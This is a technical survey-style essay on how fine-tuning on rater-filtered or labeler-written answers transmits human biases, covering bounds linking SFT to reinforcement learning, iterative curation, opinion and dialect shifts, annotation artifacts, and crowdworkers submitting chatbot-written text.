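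The first round moves the model by 0.18 nats. A 29% acceptance rate could move it by at most 1.24 nats, so these raters, who often reject good answers and accept bad ones, apply about a seventh of the possible selection. Even so, the share of long answers rises by 22 percentage points. A small divergence does not guarantee a small bias unless the developer reweights the accepted answers before training.

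### Why training on approved answers raises approval

The raters in this example accept 29% of the base model's answers and would accept 39% of the answers from a model trained on the approved ones. The rate rises even though the SFT loss has no term for acceptance. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) repeat the proof line by line in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. With acceptance as the reward, the objective $J(\theta)$ is the probability that a rater accepts a new answer from the model being trained.

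First, rewrite that chance as an average over the original drafts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[A] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{p}\,A\right]$$

This holds if the trained model gives no answers that the drafting model could never have produced.

Next, use the fact that $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. (The line $u - 1$ touches the curve $\ln u$ at that point and lies above it everywhere else.) Setting $u = \pi_\theta / p$ gives

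$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[A\,(1 + \ln \pi_\theta - \ln p)\big]$$

Finally, an average over the drafts weighted by $A$ equals $a$ times an average over the accepted answers, so

$$J(\theta) \ge a + a\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln \pi_\theta] - a\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p]$$

Only the middle term depends on the model being trained. It equals $-a$ times the SFT loss on accepted answers, so lowering the loss raises the bound.

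The constants matter. Zhu and colleagues drop them in their final line, which is harmless for choosing $\theta$ but leaves a right-hand side that can never be positive. A chance of acceptance is never negative, so that version is true of any model at all. With the constants kept, the bound becomes

$$J(\theta) \ge a\,\big[\,1 + D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) - D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\,\big]$$

Before training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $p$ and the bound equals the true figure, $a$. After perfect training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $q$ and the last term is zero. In the example with long answers, the bound is then 34% and the true figure is 39%. For a yes-or-no rule that accepts 5%, the bound is then 20%, though the raters would accept every answer. The bound loosens as $\pi_\theta/p$ moves away from 1, so it is weakest for strict filters and for models that have moved far from $p$.

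This gap is a partial answer to the objection that imitation optimizes nothing. SFT on filtered answers optimizes for approval, but by a limited amount that the filter sets in advance.

Some newer methods try to tighten the bound. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) presents Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each training answer by the probability the model currently gives it. Zhu and colleagues prove that this tightens the bound, but also find that the model can drift. With 10,000 training examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning beat SFT on mathematics (27.8% against 16.7%). On medical questions it scored 29.2%, below both SFT (33.4%) and the untrained base model (31.4%). Adding a KL penalty towards the base model raised the medical score to 42.0%. In principle, a tighter bound should also strengthen raters' biases, but these tests can't show whether it does because they measured correctness, not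 raters' approval.

### Filtering again and again

A developer can fine-tune a model on approved drafts, have the new model write more drafts, and filter those too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this process is repeated. In its setup, a user sees $K$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the user's reward for that candidate. The next model learns only from the candidates that users picked.

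When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r}$. After $t$ rounds the factor is proportional to $e^{tr}$, which gives the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 1/t$ and the initial model as the reference. Twenty rounds would match preference optimization with $\beta = 0.05$, even though nobody trained a reward model or calculated a penalty. A small $K$ weakens the effect, because no answer's probability can grow more than $K$-fold in one round. *Agent Q* (2024) makes the related point that when methods alternate filtering and fine-tuning, only the limited number of training rounds restrains divergence.

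Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ increases every round, by an amount at least proportional to its variance, until the model produces only answers with the highest reward. An acceptance filter works in much the same way. Each round increases expected acceptance by the variance of $A$ across the drafts divided by $a$. In the example with long answers, this is $0.0289/0.29$, or about ten percentage points. With more rounds, the model comes closer to giving only correct long answers, since raters accept those most often.

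That outcome depends on raters continuing to notice mistakes in long answers. Suppose instead that they accept wrong long answers at the same 0.6 rate as correct long ones, with the other numbers unchanged. The share of correct answers then goes from 50% to 61%, 60% and 56% over three rounds, and eventually returns to 50%, when every answer is long. The raters' acceptance rate rises the whole time. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall when they optimized against a reward model. Here, supervised training on approved drafts produces it without a reward model.

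Adding answers from a fixed source in every round limits the drift. If users choose among four candidates and the training data has one chosen answer for every five reference answers, the model stays within 0.92 nats of the reference source however many rounds follow, according to a theorem by Ferbach and colleagues. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They filtered generated images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to any class, without favoring a particular one. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

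Later papers relax the assumption that raters share one fixed taste and choose honestly. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows raters to disagree with each other and to be inconsistent themselves, and again uses reference data to stabilize the process. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows people's tastes to change as they see more of the model's output. If the model trains only on user-selected data, whichever kind of output starts with an advantage eventually dominates. With enough reference data, the process reaches the same stable result from any starting point.

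In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), malicious selection steadily lowered the reward for honest users, even when training included a limited amount of real reference data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) trained two image models that shared some of their selected data, with one model's data selected for warm colors and the other's for cool colors. Stronger selection for the first model lowered the second model's reward. These image results don't show how fast a language model would drift, since a language model learns from a finite sample and copies it imperfectly, but they give developers a good reason to record how many rounds of filtered data a model descends from.

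### Answers that people wrote from scratch

The lower bound doesn't cover hand-written demonstrations, because a labeler who writes and submits one answer leaves no rejected drafts from which to calculate an acceptance rate. The labeler probably discarded several phrasings while writing, but nobody recorded them. Counting every written answer as accepted doesn't help, because without rejections there's no pattern of approval for training to exploit. One could instead accept only the labeler's exact wording, as Jiang and colleagues do with their hidden reward, but then $J$ is the chance of reproducing that wording, which isn't what a rater judges.

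It is possible to work backwards from the trained model instead, using the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Take the base model as the reference, treat the SFT model as the best policy, and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. If we ran preference optimization on the base model with this implied reward, the optimal result would be the SFT model. In the earlier example, the implied reward is about $2.2\beta$ higher for confident answers than for hedged ones.

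When the training data are the base model's own drafts after filtering, the formula gives an implied reward of $\beta \ln A$ plus a constant, so the reward tracks raters' approval by construction. It isn't guaranteed to do so when the answers are hand-written.

But every distribution maximizes some reward of this kind, provided the base model could have produced its answers. If a base model is fine-tuned on shipping forecasts, the formula yields a reward for sounding like one. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) treats any language model as the optimal policy for an implicit reward and reads that reward's values from the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. Because the algebra works for any logits, it can't show that the reward reflects anyone's judgment.

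For hand-written demonstrations, the claim that an SFT model is optimized towards labelers' judgment is meaningful only if the implied reward predicts which new answers raters approve. A developer can test this by collecting pairs of answers from outside the training set, asking raters to choose between them, and counting how often they choose the one with the higher implied reward, measured by the log ratio. If the result is close to 50%, the claim fails for that dataset. A high result could reflect quality as well as taste, so some pairs should be equally correct and differ only in tone or length.

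Two papers come close to running this test. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic-HH, a public set of human comparisons between answers. They trained only on the preferred answer from each pair, then measured which answer in unseen pairs got the higher probability. Plain SFT gave higher probability to the rejected answers. Two methods that also learned a reward, by contrasting the training answers with the model's own output, gave higher probability to the preferred answers.

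The researchers compared raw probabilities, but the implied reward depends on changes from the base model, so this result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Suppose the base model gives a preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and a rejected one −90, and SFT raises these to −80 and −78. The rejected answer is still more likely, yet the implied reward is $8\beta$ higher for the preferred answer. The success of the reward-learning methods suggests that approved answers carry information about raters' preferences. However, these answers were winners of two-way comparisons, which apply at most 0.19 nats of selection if both answers came from the same model. We may not learn much from them about answers written without a competitor.

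In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that SFT is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior. They then trained the SFT model further, using the log ratio of its original probabilities to those of a half-trained checkpoint as the reward. Across four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o preferred the results to the original SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. When the reward was the SFT model's raw log-probability, the range fell to 40% to 51%, partly because each added token lowers the total, so the reward favors short answers.

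The ratio therefore contains a usable signal, at least when a model is the judge. But the reference model was a checkpoint from halfway through SFT, and an earlier checkpoint worked less well. The demonstrations also came largely from other language models. The experiment doesn't show whether the ratio of an SFT model to its base predicts human approval. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since the same kind of ratio can score answers in models trained on comparisons, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tries to explain why it works poorly there.

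### What the later penalty leaves out

The implied reward also shows what a KL penalty leaves uncounted. Write RL for the final model after preference optimization. For any of its answers, $\ln(\text{RL}/\text{base})$ is the sum of $\ln(\text{RL}/\text{SFT})$ and $\ln(\text{SFT}/\text{base})$. Averaging over the final model's answers gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{RL}\,\|\,\text{base}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{RL}\,\|\,\text{SFT}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{RL}}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right]$$

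The usual penalty contains only the first term on the right. The second term is the implied reward of the final model's answers, apart from the scale $\beta$ and the constant for each prompt.

In the example of confident and hedged answers, where preference optimization raised confidence from 90% to 95%, the penalty counts 0.017 nats of the divergence from the base model and misses 0.478. The missed part grew by 0.11 nats during preference optimization, from 0.368 at the end of SFT, so the penalty also missed most of the new divergence. Returning to the base model's even split would reduce the divergence from it to zero, but the penalty would be 0.511 nats.

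Rearranging the decomposition shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{RL}}[r] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{RL}\,\|\,\text{SFT}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{RL}}\!\left[r + \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{RL}\,\|\,\text{base})$$

Using the SFT model as the reference is equivalent to using the base model and adding the implied reward to the reward model's score. If the demonstration writers and the raters both favor confident answers, training rewards confidence twice. The added reward is small when the KL coefficient is as low as InstructGPT's, so the size of this effect in real training has to be measured.

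The uncounted term includes biases but also changes developers want to keep, such as the basic habit of answering questions. A penalty measured from the base model would count both kinds of change alike and so discourage both.

A developer who has all three models can estimate the missing term by sampling answers from the final model and averaging each answer's log-probability under the SFT model minus its log-probability under the base model. Sampling is unnecessary if SFT perfectly learned the base model's own drafts after a yes-or-no filter that accepted 5% of them, and the final model gives only answers that the filter would have accepted. The log ratio is then 3.0 nats for every answer, so the penalty omits 3.0 nats regardless of how else preference optimization changes the model.

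## Choosing and instructing the labelers

What labelers write or accept depends on their background, the developer's instructions, and any examples they see before they start. Two groups of raters could each accept 5% of a model's drafts and still keep very different answers. A developer usually chooses the labelers, instructions, and examples together, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards. Separating them matters because hiring a more varied team won't fix a problem caused by the guidelines.

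### Opinions and dialects

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of people in the United States. They recorded how much probability each model gave to each option, then compared this with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the agreement score is

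$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N-1}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability, counted in steps between options, that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose a group splits evenly between the first two of four options and the model puts everything on the first. Half the probability has to move one step, so the score is $1 - 0.5/3 = 0.83$.

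These are some of the average scores for an OpenAI base model and a model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matches every group in the table less well than the base model does, so the result is misleadingly summarized, as it often is, as tuning having made the models liberal. The loss is smallest for liberals and high earners. One reason for the poorer match is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while members of a real group disagree with one another.

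The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best look somewhat like InstructGPT's young, well-educated labelers. Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the labelers caused the match, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or labelers behind its production models. The surveys also covered only the United States, and most of the InstructGPT labelers who reported a nationality weren't American. Human feedback doesn't always produce this shift, since AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models. The study covered only finished models, all of them now old, so it can't show whether the change came from SFT or later training.

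Researchers can separate the two stages only if developers release the SFT model as well as the final one. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used open models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, most of which had both versions available. One test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to name the word.

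The Mistral base model was right about 8% of the time in each dialect. One SFT version gained 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English, while another gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3, respectively. Preference optimization changed these results much less, so most of the gap between dialects arose during SFT.

This comparison isolates the effect of the SFT stage, but not the influence of people. Other language models generated much of the training data, so the gap may not come from labelers' dialects. The base models also played the game so badly that a gap between dialects would have been hard to see. SFT may have taught them to play and so revealed a weakness with Indian and Nigerian English that dated from pretraining. Retesting the base models on each dialect with a few solved games in the prompt would help show whether the weakness was there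 before SFT.

Some choices unrelated to hiring also affect how well a model handles different languages. Tülu 2's SFT data was intended to be in English, but 13.1% was in other languages, mostly from conversations that users had shared. The model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. The SFT data for another model, Zephyr, was 99.9% English, and on a separate question-answering task Zephyr did significantly worse than its base model in six of the nine languages. This is weak evidence because the two models had different base models, but a language filter added to tidy the data could matter more than the labelers' nationalities.

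Ryan and colleagues also compared models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's base model agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans by 2.5 percentage points, but the chat version agreed with Americans more by 3.5 points. The base model agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians, and this difference grew to 4.5 points in the chat version. The differences between agreement with Americans and agreement with Germans or Australians didn't change significantly. The other models showed similar trends. Meta never released the SFT model for Llama 2 Chat, so the Llama 2 results show the combined effect of SFT and RLHF.

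A reward model's opinions do not always pass to the language model trained against it. The reward model for Starling, another of the open models, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2023 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.85), although its training feedback came from GPT-4. The language model trained against it kept a ranking close to its base model's. Ryan and colleagues infer that preference training does not change a model's opinions on subjects its prompts never raise. If the same holds for SFT, labelers' views on a topic matter mainly when the prompts give them a reason to write about it.

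### The "delve" question

A popular explanation for ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" is that the word is common in the English of the people who trained it, with Nigerian English the usual example. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested parts of this explanation. In 26.7 million biomedical abstracts, they found 21 words whose use rose sharply between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and which ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

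They then looked for the words in the International Corpus of English, which collects samples of regional varieties, and found that they weren't especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the regional explanation, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. At its 2020 rate in the abstracts, "delve" would appear 0.58 times in a sample of that size. The sample for a variety where the word was three times as common might still contain it only once or twice.

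The regional explanation also requires that speakers of that variety supplied a good share of the training data and that training passed on their habit. Outsiders don't know who rated ChatGPT's answers, and Nigerian wasn't among the most common nationalities in the InstructGPT survey.

Juzek and Ward compared Llama 2's base and chat versions. They gave both models human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions of them, and calculated per-word entropy, which they use to measure how surprising a text is to a model. The base model's entropy was about the same for both kinds of text (1.616 for human, 1.633 for ChatGPT), but the chat model's was clearly lower for ChatGPT's (0.886, against 1.051 for human). Some part of the training between the base and chat versions therefore made ChatGPT's style more predictable. The cause could be SFT, RLHF or both. Because the measure covers whole texts, the 21 words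 may not explain the difference.

Juzek and Ward also asked people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one without. The 607 ratings showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" was in the first sentence, participants preferred the other abstract. Juzek and Ward suspect that by 2024 many people had learned to associate the word with ChatGPT, which would make them poor stand-ins for the original raters. Forcing the words into abstracts where they didn't fit may also have made those versions worse.

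Their own guess is that rushed raters treat certain words as a sign of quality because words are quicker to check than content. That shortcut wouldn't depend on where the raters live. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) returns to the influence of human feedback. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from single words to a rhetorical figure, the emphatic correction in which a writer rejects one description in favor of another. It considers RLHF the probable main cause but calls this attribution "inferential" because it compares human writing with tuned models and doesn't measure a base model. It also names the copywriting and motivational posts in pretraining data as a cause. The overuse is therefore well documented, and training after the base model probably contributes, but the link to labelers' regional English is still conjecture.

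### A dataset built to carry stated values

Developers can also decide in advance which views the demonstrations will express. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) did this openly at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. Their experiment isolates the effect of SFT because they fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on the demonstrations without any preference training.

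For OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), researchers chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. According to the paper, the positions drew largely on American and international human rights law and on Western movements for equality.

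The training set had only 80 questions with answers, about 120 kilobytes of text. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, using the researchers' outlines for the ten targeted questions. The researchers checked the other 70 answers and changed them where necessary. They then fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, for two epochs.

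For the test, each model answered 40 new questions three times. Three evaluators rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The largest models received these average scores:

| Category | Base model | Values-targeted model |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
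| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The mean rating across categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The targeted models' ratings increased with model size, and the largest models improved most over their base versions. In most of the 18 capability tests, the largest targeted model scored within one percentage point of its base model. The evaluators judged agreement with the developer's positions, so the higher ratings show that training moved the models toward those positions. Someone who rejects the positions could see the same change as damage.

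Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched in length to the targeted answers and described by OpenAI as "of similar size and writing style". Good prose alone doesn't explain the values-targeted models' improvement, because they did significantly better than the controls in the human ratings, and the largest control model's automatic toxicity scores fell between those of the base and targeted models.

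But the control passages were ordinary text, while the targeted set and the test both used questions and answers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer a question directly. The base model's reply about treating cancer, for instance, turned into a rant about diet and the pharmaceutical industry. A closer control would keep the same writer and format but take different positions. Solaiman and Dennison themselves propose a control set with opposite values.

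The improvement was also uneven, with scores rising by 1.80 for human characteristics and only 0.21 for terrorism. The paper prints five of the ten targeted questions. Two of them concern beauty and likeability, and none concerns terrorism, so the demonstrations may have worked best on subjects close to those they covered. The model also generalized somewhat more widely, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. The researchers speculate that the model was extrapolating from pretraining text that already took the desired stance. If so, a developer would find it harder to bring out views that are rare in the pretraining data.

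Detailed instructions didn't remove the writer's influence. One training question was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline called for a referral to a licensed medical professional. The finished answer mentions no doctor and instead suggests a domestic violence hotline or the police, which is probably better advice but wasn't in the outline.

The tuned model may also have picked up the writer's phrasing. The training answer about beauty describes the views of "some people", then "other people", then "still others". When asked who the most beautiful person is, the model used the same sequence, though no position statement called for it. One sample can't show that the model copied the sequence, but such copying is an expected effect of SFT.

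In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself. She wasn't a professional writer, and the model's output was about as weak as her samples. The answers also seemed more biased, though the researchers didn't investigate why. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that with this kind of dataset it is critical to consider the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators.

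### Examples that writers copy

Instructions usually include a few sample items, and writers tend to imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language benchmarks, most of them sets of questions written by crowdworkers. They identified the most common word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, this pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the items the workers then wrote.

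Some of this overlap would happen anyway, because many English questions begin with "What is". To isolate the effect of the examples, a small experiment had ten participants write questions from the original instructions, with and without the examples. Among questions about the duration of events, 68% used "how long" with examples and 38% without. Among questions about which person or thing a passage refers to, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. Examples also reduced the number of different patterns from ten to four in one task and from nine to five in the other.

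Parmar and colleagues then fine-tuned models on seven of the datasets, with no preference training. When the smaller models trained only on questions that followed the pattern, they scored 55.9 on similar test questions and 42.2 on the rest. Adding the other training questions raised the second score to 52.4 and hardly changed the first. The lower score was therefore due in large part to the missing variety, and not just to the difficulty of the unusual questions. The most extreme case was DROP, a test of numerical reasoning with many questions about football scores, where the score on questions outside the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9.

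The paper concludes that larger models are generally less sensitive, citing a relative drop of 8.3%, compared with 24.5% for smaller models. But only the smaller models' average includes the DROP dataset. On the six datasets that both averages share, the drops are about 8% for the larger models and 16% for the smaller ones. For BART, a second family of models, they are 22% and 28%. All these models are old and small by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to how large the drop would be for a modern model.

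The copied patterns were mostly in the questions, so this experiment shows how narrow prompts limit a model, not whether a model picks up a labeler's phrasing in answers. It is still relevant to demonstration datasets because labelers wrote most of InstructGPT's SFT prompts. As one remedy, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples.

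### When instructions help

Defenders of guidelines and screening can fairly reply that these exist to remove personal quirks. How much that improves the data depends on the number of writers. Suppose that $n$ labelers contribute equally to a dataset, and that each one's answers are more assertive than the target by a shared amount $s$ plus a personal amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the dataset's average assertiveness is

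$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the labelers begin with no shared bias and $\sigma = 1$. Instructions halve $\sigma$ but shift every labeler 0.3 in the direction the developer prefers. The error falls from 1 to 0.34 with one labeler but rises from 0.025 to 0.096 with 40, because little individual error was left to remove.

The result changes if the labelers already share a bias. If those 40 people started out 0.5 too assertive and the instructions brought that down to 0.3, the error would fall from 0.275 to 0.096. Whether instructions help a large team therefore depends mainly on whether the developer's taste is closer to the target quality than the labelers' shared taste.

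The average also leaves out how much the answers vary, which the model learns during SFT. Developers want labelers to agree on arithmetic, but on a question such as when to propose marriage, strict guidelines may replace several reasonable answers with one, and the model then learns only that one. People who disagree with a written guideline can at least find it and object, which they can't do with an unwritten preference.

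## Collecting written answers

Guidelines describe the answer a developer wants, but labelers decide how much effort to put into writing it. A labeler paid $1 per summary earns $15 an hour if each one takes four minutes, and $60 an hour if each takes one minute. This pay rewards labeler shortcuts, which are ways to satisfy the instructions without the intended effort. A model trained on the answers learns from the shortcuts too.

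### Shortcuts and personal patterns

The best measurements of writing shortcuts come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For a dataset called SNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict which of the three kinds a sentence was, without using the caption. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common kind. On MultiNLI, a later dataset covering more genres, it was right about 53% of the time.

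The classifier could do this because the writers reused a few tricks. To contradict a caption, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something that might be true, they invented a purpose for the activity. To write a true sentence, they sometimes just deleted words from the caption. Of the true sentences, 8.8% used only words from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the other two kinds. The guidelines gave "animals outdoors" as a true description of two dogs in a field, and both words became signs of a true sentence. Parmar and colleagues found a similar effect with copied question patterns.

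The fault lay in the mix of sentences rather than in any single one, which makes it hard to remove afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two kinds of sentence, where it would become a new clue. Models trained on the full data also relied on the clues. The strongest of the three tested scored 93.4% on sentences the simple classifier had guessed correctly and 72.7% on the rest.

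Individual writers also have habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on MultiNLI and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Telling the model who wrote each example raised its accuracy on all three, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. The model could often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall).

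The researchers then tested the model on questions from writers it hadn't trained on. In OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of new writers. To check whether some writers wrote harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions hardly changed in MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so difficulty can't have been the main problem in those two datasets.

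These results concern classification and question answering with models that are now very old, and not all of them apply to demonstrations. A demonstration has no label, so a model can't guess one from the wording the way the SNLI models did. But SFT trains directly on the wording, so a model can learn a writer's favorite opening phrase even if the phrase predicts nothing else. Writers' habits therefore probably pass to an SFT model more easily than to a classifier.

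The number of examples per writer seems to matter less than whether a few writers dominate. MultiNLI had about 1,060 examples per writer and OpenBookQA had 65, yet MultiNLI showed the weaker effect. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MultiNLI is larger and its work was spread more evenly. InstructGPT's roughly 40 labelers would each have written about 320 demonstrations if they had shared the work equally, but OpenAI hasn't published how it was divided.

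Both experiments suggest checks that a developer could run on demonstrations. One is to calculate validation loss on writers who contributed nothing to the training set, since a model that has learned its writers' habits will look better than it is on more answers from the same people. The other adapts the test with hidden captions. Train one model on prompts and answers, train a second on the answers alone, and compare them on new examples:

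$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\phi}(y_i)$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the model that is never given a prompt. If $\Delta_i$ is close to zero for a long answer, the labeler could have written nearly the same thing without reading the question.

### Labelers who paste in model output

Since late 2022, the easiest shortcut for workers has been to ask a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how common this was on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid workers $1 to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words and received 46 distinct summaries.

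GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector. They used the abstracts and 128 summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT as human examples, and 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts as synthetic ones. The detector was right on 99% of held-out summaries. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic at a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a cutoff of 98%.

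The researchers also logged keystrokes, which the detector didn't use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classified all five as human. This is some evidence that the detector works, but weak, because a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The pasting data is more useful. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the detector marked 10 as synthetic, which suggests that the pasted text came from a chatbot.

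In a follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 summaries were synthetic. The researchers then assigned 720 workers to different combinations of requests and obstacles meant to discourage language model use. With neither, the estimate was 27.6%. Asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it together lowered the estimate to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" barely changed it.

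The synthetic summaries were much more alike than the human ones, but they kept more of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information (40.1% against 31.2%). A developer who checks the quality of each answer separately would therefore tend to keep the pasted ones and miss the loss of variety. A direct request not to use chatbots lowered keyword retention by 6.2% among the summaries that the detector classified as human.

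Later measurements vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four of 50) and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect coordinated accounts, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. The study had no ground truth to check either figure against.

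When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking pasting had not made participants put in more effort. The suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, although that difference could be chance. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 survey by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text had noticed model-written responses. Of those 44, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of model use, which Xu and Malkin's timings don't support. Six of the 44 had left the suspected responses in their data with no special treatment.

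Detection is likely to get harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily catch naive use but fall toward chance when an AI agent answers a whole survey in the character of a particular respondent. These agents still left traces in their behavior across a survey, and combining several of these cues worked better than any existing detector. A developer with many answers from each labeler could look for similar patterns across them.

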